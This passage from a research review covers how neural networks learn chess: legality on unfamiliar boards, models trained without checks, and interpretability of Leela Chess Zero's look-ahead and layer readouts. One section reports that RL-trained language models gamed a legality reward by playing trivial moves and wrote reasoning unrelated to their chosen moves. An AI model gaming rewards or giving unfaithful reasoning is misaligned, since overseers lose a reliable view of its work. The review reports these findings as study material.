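The network could have first learned to move its own pieces because this pattern is useful in every position. With 30 legal moves, spreading the probability evenly over all 1,968 outputs gives a legal-move mass of 1.5%. If a player has 12 pieces, about 370 of the outputs start on their squares. Spreading the probability evenly over those outputs alone raises the mass to about 8% and reduces the loss by 2.4 bits per position. To do this, the network needs only information about whose turn it is and where that player's pieces are.

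The order of learning shows that the network picks up a broad regularity before it solves a particular puzzle. We would expect this whether it was learning rules or statistical patterns. Its results on unfamiliar boards are better evidence, because it cannot have copied its answers from identical positions.

| Test boards | Top move is legal | Top move matches Stockfish's |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
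| Familiar game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Unfamiliar puzzles | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Game positions with two bishops on one colour | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Up to 15 knights and four rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

Chess960 is a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start of the game. The network's high rate of legal moves on these boards is good evidence that it learned how individual pieces move and can apply this to new arrangements. For example, a third queen moves like the other two, so the network does not need to have trained on a board with three queens to move one legally.

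Legality sometimes depends on several pieces at once. A pinned piece cannot move out of the line of attack because that would expose its own king. In the unfamiliar puzzles, the network illegally moved the pinned piece in four of the 342 positions that had one. Those were its only illegal moves in that test set.

The network's ability to choose good moves transfers to unfamiliar boards less well than its ability to choose legal ones. However, agreement with Stockfish is hard to compare between rows because a puzzle normally has one good move and a starting position has many. In Chess960, the network's move was among Stockfish's top ten 88.8% of the time.

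The network's Chess960 openings also suggest that it repeats opening patterns from ordinary chess. In 959 starting positions, it pushed the d-pawn or the c-pawn two squares 695 times (72%). Stockfish did so in 28% of positions and divided its choices much more evenly among the pawns. The network followed the rules on unfamiliar boards, but it relied on a few moves and took less account of where the pieces stood than Stockfish did.

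A model that usually plays legal moves in ordinary test positions can also make illegal moves in positions those tests miss. Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 transformers on chess games written as lists of moves, then had an opponent try to force each model into an illegal move. On each turn, the opponent chose the legal move after which the model gave the highest probability to any single illegal reply.

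None of the 24 models always played legally. One of them, which learned by predicting the next token in 10 million random games, made an illegal move in 17% of games when its opponent played the legal moves the model rated most likely, in 67% when the opponent played random moves, and in 97% when the opponent looked for errors. These rates are for whole games, so they are higher than per-move rates. A model with a 1% chance of an illegal move each turn would make at least one in about 45% of 60-turn games. Even so, the 97% rate means that legal positions where the model makes an illegal move are easy to find by searching.

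The two studies are compatible. Mészáros and colleagues did not choose their boards to expose the network's mistakes, and their network receives the position as input, whereas the models in the other study must infer it from the moves. Playing legally on most unfamiliar boards is an easier standard than following the rules in every possible game.

### Training without any checks

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, removed check from the training data to find out what a model could learn about it from the rest of chess. A player whose king is in check must move the king, capture the attacking piece or block the attack. The researchers kept only the 9.1% of Lichess games in which no check occurred and trained models of four sizes to predict the next move, with each move encoded as a single token.

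They tested these models at the first check in each of 1,704 games held out of training. The model reads the game up to the checking move and gives a probability to every possible reply. They compared these models with models trained on ordinary games, using the checkpoint that predicted moves before the first check about equally well. This is fairer than matching the amount of training, because models learn at different speeds from different games.

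| Parameters | Training games | Tokens read (millions) | Legal-move mass | Played reply ranked first among legal ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.7 million | No checks | 600 | 45.3% | 65.2% |
| 9.7 million | Ordinary | 200 | 84.7% | 67.8% |
| 24 million | No checks | 600 | 47.7% | 66.1% |
| 24 million | Ordinary | 200 | 88.7% | 71.0% |
| 64 million | No checks | 600 | 50.7% | 66.6% |
| 64 million | Ordinary | 200 | 90.8% | 71.1% |
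| 163 million | No checks | 450 | 51.8% | 67.6% |
| 163 million | Ordinary | 150 | 90.3% | 70.3% |

The last column covers the 1,533 positions with at least two legal replies. Choosing uniformly among the legal replies would match the played reply 29.0% of the time, and always choosing the move most common in the training games would match it 40.5% of the time. The models trained without checks did much better than both baselines and were only three to five percentage points behind the models trained on ordinary games.

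This ranking ignores illegal moves, so a model can put an illegal move first overall and still rank the played reply first among the legal ones. The models trained without checks put about half of their probability on illegal moves, so they clearly had not learned that a player must answer a check. But they had learned a lot about which legal reply a person would choose, perhaps because capturing an undefended attacker is a good idea whether or not the attacker is giving check.

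To test whether the models also responded to the check itself, Marosi and Antal paired boards. On both boards, the same piece can make the same two quiet moves. One move answers the check on the first board, and the other answers it on the second. A model that always favours the same move can be right on only one board. The models trained without checks preferred the legal move on both boards in 65% of pairs at the smallest size and 78% at the largest. Models trained on ordinary games did so in 93% to 97% of pairs.

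The models could learn some of this from games without checks, because players in those games never move the king to an attacked square or move a piece pinned to the king out of the line of attack. In a related experiment on 9.7-million-parameter models, leaving positions where these restrictions applied out of the loss reduced the contribution of the other training data to answering checks by 63%. Leaving out random groups of positions reduced it by 33% or 19%.

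The table has one checkpoint and one training run for each size, so it cannot show how the preferences developed. Marosi and Antal tracked preferences over many checkpoints in models trained on ordinary games, but without any training signal from replies to check. As the 64-million-parameter model got better at predicting other moves, the total probability it gave to moves that ignored the check hardly fell. It was still 48% at the last checkpoint, compared with 2% for a model that had trained on the replies.

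The researchers then trained that model on replies to check. Within eight updates, moves that ignored the check fell from 48% to 14%, and the total probability of legal moves rose from 44% to 73%. The model's most probable legal reply matched the move played in 62–64% of positions throughout, so a study that recorded only the top legal move would have missed most of this change. Probabilities rescaled over the legal moves would have shown more of it, since king moves rose from about 45% to 64% of the legal total.

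Such fast learning suggests that the model already had most of what it needed. To test whether it would have learned any new rule about checks just as quickly, the researchers scrambled the labels so that each reply to check consistently stood for a different move. Models trained from scratch needed about as much data to learn the scrambled rule as the real one. Models that had already trained on the rest of the games needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data for the scrambled rule as for the real one, so their head start was specific to real chess.

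The smallest model trained without checks did not learn a single rule for answering them. Marosi and Antal trained it further on 3,072 examples of replies to a knight's check, which a player cannot block. The total probability it gave to legal moves rose from 57% to 90% in other positions with a knight's check. In positions where blocking was the only legal reply, that probability fell from 39% to 35%, and training on the same number of ordinary moves caused an equal drop. The model had apparently learned to move the king or capture the knight, not that any legal reply must end the attack. This result comes from one run and 92 blocking positions, but a general understanding of check should have improved both kinds of position.

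### Better moves with unrelated reasoning

General-purpose language models usually go through two further stages of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers, so the data are fixed. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and becomes more likely to repeat those that receive a high reward. This creates some of the feedback found in self-play, because the model's preferences affect which answers it trains on, though the set of positions may still be fixed.

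Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, trained Qwen2.5 7B-Instruct, an open language model with seven billion parameters, in both stages. Some versions first learned mainly from positions paired with a single best move, and others mainly from best lines of four to six plies followed by the expected change in the engine's evaluation. During reinforcement learning, the model answered each question eight times, writing some reasoning before each answer.

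The researchers measured each version on 400 positions. Move quality is the rank of the chosen move among all legal moves, scaled so that the best move scores 1 and the worst scores 0. A random legal move would score about 0.5 on average.

| Training data before reinforcement learning | Legal moves, before and after | Average quality of legal moves, before and after | Trivial moves, before and after |
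|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly best moves | 55% → 98% | 0.62 → 0.82 | 3% → 12% |
| Mainly best lines | 52% → 93% | 0.60 → 0.75 | 3% → 25% |
| Both, one after the other | 54% → 98% | 0.58 → 0.83 | 2% → 22% |
| Another model's answers to this task only, in a smaller test | 34% → 82% | 0.63 → 0.52 | 4% → 55% |

Trivial moves are pawn moves at the edge of the board and aimless shuffles of the king or rook. They are usually legal, so a model can raise its reward by playing them regardless of the position. In the smaller test, the model played legal moves far more often, but more than half of its moves became trivial and the average quality of its legal moves fell.

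The quality scores before and after reinforcement learning cover different positions, because each average leaves out illegal moves. Before reinforcement learning, the version trained mainly on best moves played a legal move in only 55% of positions, which may have been the easier ones. Comparing only positions in which both versions played legally would solve this. If illegal moves count as zero instead, the score rises from 0.34 to 0.80. But the same method gives a rise from 0.21 to 0.43 in the last row, where the average quality of legal moves fell, so it is better to report legality and quality separately.

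Reinforcement learning also changed how the written reasoning related to the move. A second language model, gpt-oss-120b, graded the reasoning from 1 to 10 for effectiveness, efficiency and faithfulness (whether the final move followed from the text). The average grade fell from 5.0 to 2.2 for the version trained on best moves, even though its moves improved, and rose from 4.9 to 5.1 for the version trained on best lines. In one response with the lowest faithfulness score, the model considered moving its king to f2 and activating its rooks, then played the pawn move b2b3.

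The reward depends only on the answer, so a model can choose a better move while giving irrelevant reasoning. Training on best moves had taught one version to choose a move immediately, so its parameters may already have made a good move likely before it wrote anything. Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that this version combined strong hidden ability with weak reasoning in words, while training on best lines may have taught the other version how positions develop. They did not test this possible explanation.

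The grades are also imperfect evidence. The grading model's faithfulness scores had a correlation of 0.68 with one researcher's scores and 0.43 with another's. The grader can only check whether the text fits the move. A model could choose its move first and then write a convincing justification, which would get a high grade. Text that looks irrelevant could also affect how the model computes its move.

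Exchanging the reasoning would test its influence directly. For a given position, a researcher could have a checkpoint write many reasoning texts and calculate the move probabilities after each one. Let P(· | s, r) be the probabilities in position s after reasoning r. The influence of the text is then

average of TV(P(· | s, r), P(· | s, r′)) over pairs of texts r and r′

where TV is the total variation distance. If it is close to zero, the move hardly depends on which text the model wrote. Repeating the test at checkpoints throughout reinforcement learning would show whether the influence of the reasoning fell as the moves improved.

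### Scoring moves written as text

Marosi and Antal's models and the transformer trained on Stockfish's moves have one output for each move. Most language models write a move in several tokens. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021), for example, uses one token for the starting square and another for the destination, so e2e4 becomes e2 followed by e4.

Choosing the most likely token at each step does not always produce the most likely move. For example, a model might give 40% probability to moves from e2, split evenly between e2e3 and e2e4, and 35% to moves from g1, with 90% of that on g1f3. Choosing token by token selects e2 first and then a move with a total probability of only 20%, while g1f3 has 31.5%. If a later checkpoint shifts six percentage points from e2 to g1, the selected move changes to g1f3, even though g1f3 was already the most likely move. Researchers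 can avoid recording such false changes in preference by calculating the total probability of every legal move.

The notation can also split one move's probability across several strings. In standard chess notation, a queen move to h5 that gives check is Qh5+, but a model may write Qh5. Other moves need an extra letter when two pieces can reach the same square. *ChessQA* (2025) uses the start-and-destination format because it gives each move only one spelling. A study that uses standard notation needs to add the probabilities of all acceptable spellings, or a change in spelling may look like a change in preference.

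Small changes to the prompt can have large effects too. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) added the number of moves needed for checkmate to chess puzzle prompts. The share of legal answers rose from 5.5% to 20.0% for OpenLLaMA and fell from 19.3% to 3.1% for RedPajama, both general language models. The positions and the models' parameters were the same in both tests. Comparisons between checkpoints should therefore use several prompts, since early gains may come from learning the answer format.

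Tang also trained small models on different sets of positions and tested them on the same puzzles. One trained on 13.3 million puzzle positions gave legal moves 98.5% of the time, compared with 28.3% for one trained on positions from games between versions of Stockfish. Tang attributes the gap mainly to the kind of positions, but the second model was trained on only 54,681 positions, about 240 times fewer than the first. Training on equal numbers of puzzle and game positions would separate the effect of the kind of positions from the effect of their number.

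A model can learn to play more legal moves without getting better at finding the best one. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) used the same 100 positions to test versions of a language model from four stages of training. The share of legal moves was 38% after imitation alone and 61% after the most successful combination of methods, while agreement with Stockfish's best move stayed at 9–10%. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that rewards legal moves rather than strong ones, to preserve the styles that models learned from individual grandmasters.

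For any legal move a, the original probability is the legal-move mass multiplied by the rescaled probability:

p(a | s) = M(s) × P(a | s)

If a move's original probability rises from 10% to 20%, the model may have come to prefer it to other legal moves, or it may have shifted probability from illegal moves to legal ones. If M, the total probability of legal moves, rises from 40% to 80% over the same period, the move's rescaled probability is 25% before and after, so only the second change has happened.

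As with AlphaZero, a position's history can affect a language model's answer if its input includes the whole game. The transformer trained on Stockfish's moves avoids this because its input has no past moves, but it therefore cannot detect when a position is about to occur for the third time, which allows a player to claim a draw. It drew 41% of its fast games on Lichess.

For models that take the whole move history as input, researchers can reach each test position by several move orders and calculate the total variation distance between the resulting priors. If two move orders give priors 0.15 apart, a difference of 0.10 between checkpoints, measured with only one of those orders, is weak evidence that the model's preference in that position has changed in general.

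## Leela Chess Zero: what the final move probabilities leave out

A curve of move probabilities records a network's output but not the calculation behind it. Two checkpoints can give a move the same probability even though one has learned a calculation that the other lacks. Two studies of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, show how much a network's internal calculation can differ from its output. Both studies compare the layers of one finished network during a single evaluation of a position, rather than checkpoints from training.

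The network is a transformer with 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14, and roughly 100 million parameters. Each of the 64 squares has its own 768 activations. The network's score for a move depends only on the final activations at two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one where it lands. Its developers trained it on the results of searches by an earlier model, so its prior predicts search visits, as AlphaZero's does. The main experiments use the prior without tree search, so any calculation of later moves has to happen inside the network.

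### Traces of a later move

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether Leela takes later moves into account when it chooses the current one. To find positions that are hard to solve by simple rules of thumb, they started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept those in which Leela gave each of the solver's moves a probability of at least 50% and a much weaker network, with 390,000 parameters, gave each no more than 10%. They also required the opponent's reply to be easy to predict, so that each puzzle had one main line. About 22,500 puzzles (2.5%) remained.

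In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black must take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network works out this line, it must store information about the rook move somewhere. The researchers guessed that it would store this information on h4, where the rook will land.

They tested this with activation patching, which replaces some of a network's activations with those from a different position. For each puzzle, they generated altered versions by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece, and chose one in which the strong network's probability for the right move fell below 10% while the weak network's probabilities hardly changed. They then ran the strong network on the original puzzle but replaced its activations at one square in one layer with those from the altered version. If the right move lost probability, that square held information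 that the network was using.

The effect is measured in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the right first move. At layer 10, patching the square where the solver's second move would land lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the square with the largest effect in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the landing squares of the solver's two moves, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

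By the last layers, the landing square of the first move matters most, so information from the second move's landing square has to reach it. One attention head in layer 12 carries part of that information. An attention head copies information between squares, with a weight for each of the 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs. When Jenner and colleagues set the weight linking the two landing squares to zero, the log odds of the right move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting all the other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

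This head may be specialised for sacrifices. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the solver's first move, usually to capture the piece there, in 83% of the selected puzzles and 47% of the original puzzles. In puzzles where the reply lands elsewhere, the single weight mattered less than the other 4,095 combined.

Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to predict where the solver's second move would land. It was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. The 92% applies only to puzzles that the network solves and that have one predictable line, so accuracy in ordinary positions could be much lower. Patching, unlike the probe, also shows that the network's choice depends on this information about the second move.

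### Look-ahead or a familiar pattern?

A strong player may recognise the knight sacrifice without calculating. A network could also learn the pattern that the sacrifice works when the enemy king is in the corner, its escape square is covered and a rook can reach the h-file. It could learn exceptions too, such as a black bishop on d2 that can drop back to h6 and block the check. Such a network would need information about h4 even if it had no general method of looking ahead. Patching that square would therefore harm its choice of move, and a probe might be able to predict the rook move.

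One of the study's authors replied that pattern recognition and look-ahead lie on a continuum. A network might learn the sacrifice only for these exact squares, for their mirror images too, or as part of a broader rule about pawns that cannot capture without exposing their king. The author placed Leela's network somewhere in the middle, mainly because some of its attention heads seem to help it consider future moves in many kinds of position.

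The paper has evidence for such shared parts. Of the network's 360 attention heads, 78 mostly connect squares that a knight, bishop or rook could move between. When the solver's second move was a rook move, for example, the researchers blocked the information leaving the rook's landing square in the rook heads, which should hide what the rook could do from there. In 60% of the puzzles with longer solutions, this kind of block lowered the log odds of the right first move by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

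These results make it unlikely that the network stores every tactic separately. They do not rule out patterns built from general parts, since a network could use the same rook heads to check the conditions of a familiar sacrifice. A better test would be to leave one tactical pattern out of training, much as Marosi and Antal left out checks, and see whether the network still finds it. Jenner and colleagues claim only that the network represents later moves along one line. They did not test whether it compares several lines, as tree search does.

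### Reading move probabilities from each layer

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, a paper since retitled *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, measured which moves the same network would prefer if its later layers added nothing. Each layer updates the activations h in two steps:

x = N(r h + A(h)), then new h = N(r x + F(x))

A is the contribution of the attention heads, F is the contribution of a second block that processes each square separately, N is a rescaling of the activations, and r is a constant of about 2.34. To read layer 8, for example, the researchers set A and F to zero in layers 9 to 14. They kept the rescaling steps but removed the constants these steps normally add. The policy head, which turns the final activations into move probabilities, then produced a probability for every legal move. This is a version of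 the logit lens, a method developed for language models.

They entered the readouts in a tournament in which each one always played its top move, without search. Each player had 6,400 games.

| Readout | Elo | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 | |
| Layer 0 | 609 | 258 |
| Layer 5 | 993 | 384 |
| Layer 11 | 1,117 | 124 |
| Layer 12 | 1,356 | 239 |
| Layer 13 | 1,670 | 314 |
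| Full network | 2,268 | 598 |

Sandmann and colleagues distinguish three phases: a quick improvement in the early layers, a long plateau and a steep rise at the end. The six layers after layer 5 add 124 Elo in total, while the last three add 1,151. The readouts also played as bots on Lichess, where their ratings followed the same general pattern, though less smoothly.

The plateau in strength does not mean that the network has settled on its moves. The researchers compared each layer's ranking of the moves with the final ranking in 10,000 positions, using Kendall's τ:

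τ = (pairs of moves in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A τ of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. If τ is 0.2, 60% of the pairs of moves are in the same order in both rankings and 40% are not. The median τ was negative in the early layers, stayed low through the middle ones and rose sharply only from about layer 12. Counting only moves that reached the top five in some layer gave nearly the same result, so the pattern is not due to reordering among moves that the network never ranked highly.

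Median entropy changed only slightly over the same layers, so the network spreads its probability about as widely in the middle layers as at the end, but over different moves. In GPT-2 language models, by contrast, rankings approached the final one almost steadily across layers. The difference could come from chess, the small number of legal moves, or how this network rescales its activations.

### A winning move found and then dropped

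The full network solved 88.6% of a general set of 10,000 puzzles. In some of the puzzles it failed, an earlier layer ranked the correct move first, but later layers replaced it with another. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Their other results imply that there were about 450, or roughly two-fifths of the failures.

In one forgotten puzzle, Black is to move, and Stockfish rates the queen capture Qxf1+ as a forced win and every other move as losing. The table gives the probabilities of Qxf1+, another queen capture and two quiet queen moves.

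| Readout | Qxf1+ (wins) | Qxh2+ | Qc8 | Qd7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 23.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Layer 4 | 47.5% | 31.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Layer 8 | 51.8% | 27.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Layer 11 | 60.3% | 23.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 3.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 3.1% | 2.4% | 7.4% |
| Final output | 5.8% | 0.2% | 37.0% | 24.7% |

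The 45.7% after layer 0 is poor evidence that the network has calculated anything. Four queen captures share 98% of the probability at that stage, and only one of them wins, so the first layer may simply favour queen captures. The change at layer 12 is more informative because the network now separates the winning capture, which rises to 88.3%, from a bad one, Qxh2+, which falls from 23.3% to 3.3%. Layer 12 also contains the attention head that carries information from the second move's landing square to the first's.

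Two layers later, the winning move has a probability of 5.8%. The total variation distance between the layer 12 readout and the final output is at least 0.82, close to the largest difference between AlphaZero runs that preferred different replies to the Ruy Lopez. The network still uses the information about the later move. When the researchers set the single weight in the layer 12 head to zero, the winning move's final probability dropped from 5.8% to 1.0%.

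Neither the network's move choice nor its value estimate reflects Black's win in the puzzle position. The value estimate gives Black a 1.4% chance of winning there, but 99.8% one ply later, after Black plays Qxf1+.

The same signs of look-ahead appear across the forgotten puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues trained probes that predicted the solver's second move with up to 79% accuracy on forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% on solved ones. In 61.6% of forgotten puzzles, removing one particular weight had a larger effect than removing the other 4,095 together.

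### Why later layers drop the move

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers prefer safe moves even when a sacrifice wins. For a Stockfish score c, such as king safety, they calculated the average change that a layer's preferred moves would bring:

Δc = Σ π(m) × (c after move m − c before it), where m runs over the legal moves

Here π(m) is the probability in that layer's readout. Early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. Later layers gave more weight to protecting the model's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

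To test whether this caution causes the failures, they changed the activations during an evaluation. The best single change, at layer 13, put less weight on the opponent's threats. It raised the solve rate from 88.6% to 92.4%, well above what random changes of the same size achieved. The network solved 519 more puzzles and failed 129 that it had solved before. The change recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles, but also 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. Puzzles reward sharp play, so a less cautious network should solve more of them whatever caused the original failures. The higher recovery rate for forgotten puzzles fits the caution explanation, although these puzzles may already have been closer to being solved. The change was large, about half the average length of the activations at that layer.

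The training target does not seem to cause the forgetting. When the researchers ran Leela's self-play search on the forgotten puzzles, the right move received 93.1% of the visits on average, so the target would have favoured the right move if these positions had come up in training. The most likely explanation is that caution works well in the positions that did come up and carries over to puzzles where it fails. With enough search, the full engine still solves forgotten puzzles, but it needs more search than it would with the prior from layer 13.

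### Can a middle layer's readout be trusted?

The policy head was trained on the output of the last layer, so it may not decode activations from layer 5 correctly. A low probability at layer 5 could mean that the network does not favour the move there, or that it represents the preference in a form the policy head cannot decode. The results can be odd. In one puzzle, the input readout gives 57.5% to a pawn move on the edge of the board, although no information has yet passed between squares. The calculation also removes illegal moves and makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1, so even meaningless activations would produce what looks like a set of preferences.

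The steady rise in playing strength is good evidence that the readouts contain real information about moves. The results also seem to depend little on the method's details. Restoring the constants that the researchers removed changed the solve rate by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer and barely changed the set of forgotten puzzles.

An alternative is to train a small translator for each layer so that the policy head can better decode that layer's output. Researchers usually train such translators to reproduce the final output. That would train the translator for layer 12 to turn Qxf1+ into Qc8 and hide the disagreement that the readout is meant to detect.

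Counting a puzzle as forgotten if any layer solved it can also include puzzles that a layer solved by chance. If each of 15 readouts had an independent 5% chance of ranking the right move first, at least one would do so in 54% of puzzles. Neighbouring layers are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but a move that ranks first only briefly is still weak evidence that the network found the solution. The evidence is much stronger when the right move stays first for several layers, its rivals lose probability, and blocking information about a later move makes the right move less likely, as happened with Qxf1+.

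### What this means for training curves

Suppose that researchers had saved three checkpoints of a network like Leela's and tested them on a winning sacrifice. The numbers here are invented:

| Checkpoint | Layer 12 readout | Final probability |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 5% | 4% |
| Middle | 85% | 6% |
| Late | 85% | 90% |

The final probability of the sacrifice hardly changes between the first two checkpoints, although the network learns to find the move in that time. The probability jumps between the middle and late checkpoints, when the last layers stop suppressing the move, which layer 12 already preferred. Someone who saw only the output would think the network learned to find the sacrifice in this later period. The last layers might need little training to stop suppressing it if the missing positions started to appear in the data, because the search target for those positions strongly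 favours the right move.

AlphaZero's opening curves are flat at the start, with a nearly even prior until step 25,000. The network's output had not yet begun to favour particular first moves, but here too, some layers may have. Concept probes cannot show whether any had, because a network can represent material or king safety without any layer favouring 1.e4.

Researchers could find out by reading move probabilities from every layer at every checkpoint. For each test position, this would give a grid of probabilities by layer and training step, like the grids McGrath and colleagues made for chess concepts. It would take little more computing than measuring the prior alone, because each evaluation already produces the activations of every layer, and each readout then needs only the rescaling steps and the policy head. For each puzzle, a researcher could record the first checkpoint at which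 a middle layer reliably gives the right move the highest probability and the first at which the output does. A long gap between the two would indicate suppression.

Neither Leela study followed a single network through training. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in six Leela networks, but the networks differ in size and generation, so comparing them does not show how one network changes during training.

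A grid of readouts by layer and checkpoint would also need a control for changes in the policy head, which trains along with the layers. If the readout of layer 8 changes between two checkpoints, layer 8 may be computing something new, or the policy head may be converting the same activations into different move probabilities. For checkpoints close together, a researcher could swap the policy heads and repeat the readouts. If the change depends on which layers are used rather than which head, the network's internal preferences have probably changed. Checkpoints far apart may store information so differently that the swapped head produces nonsense, so the comparison would have to go through a series of closely spaced checkpoints.
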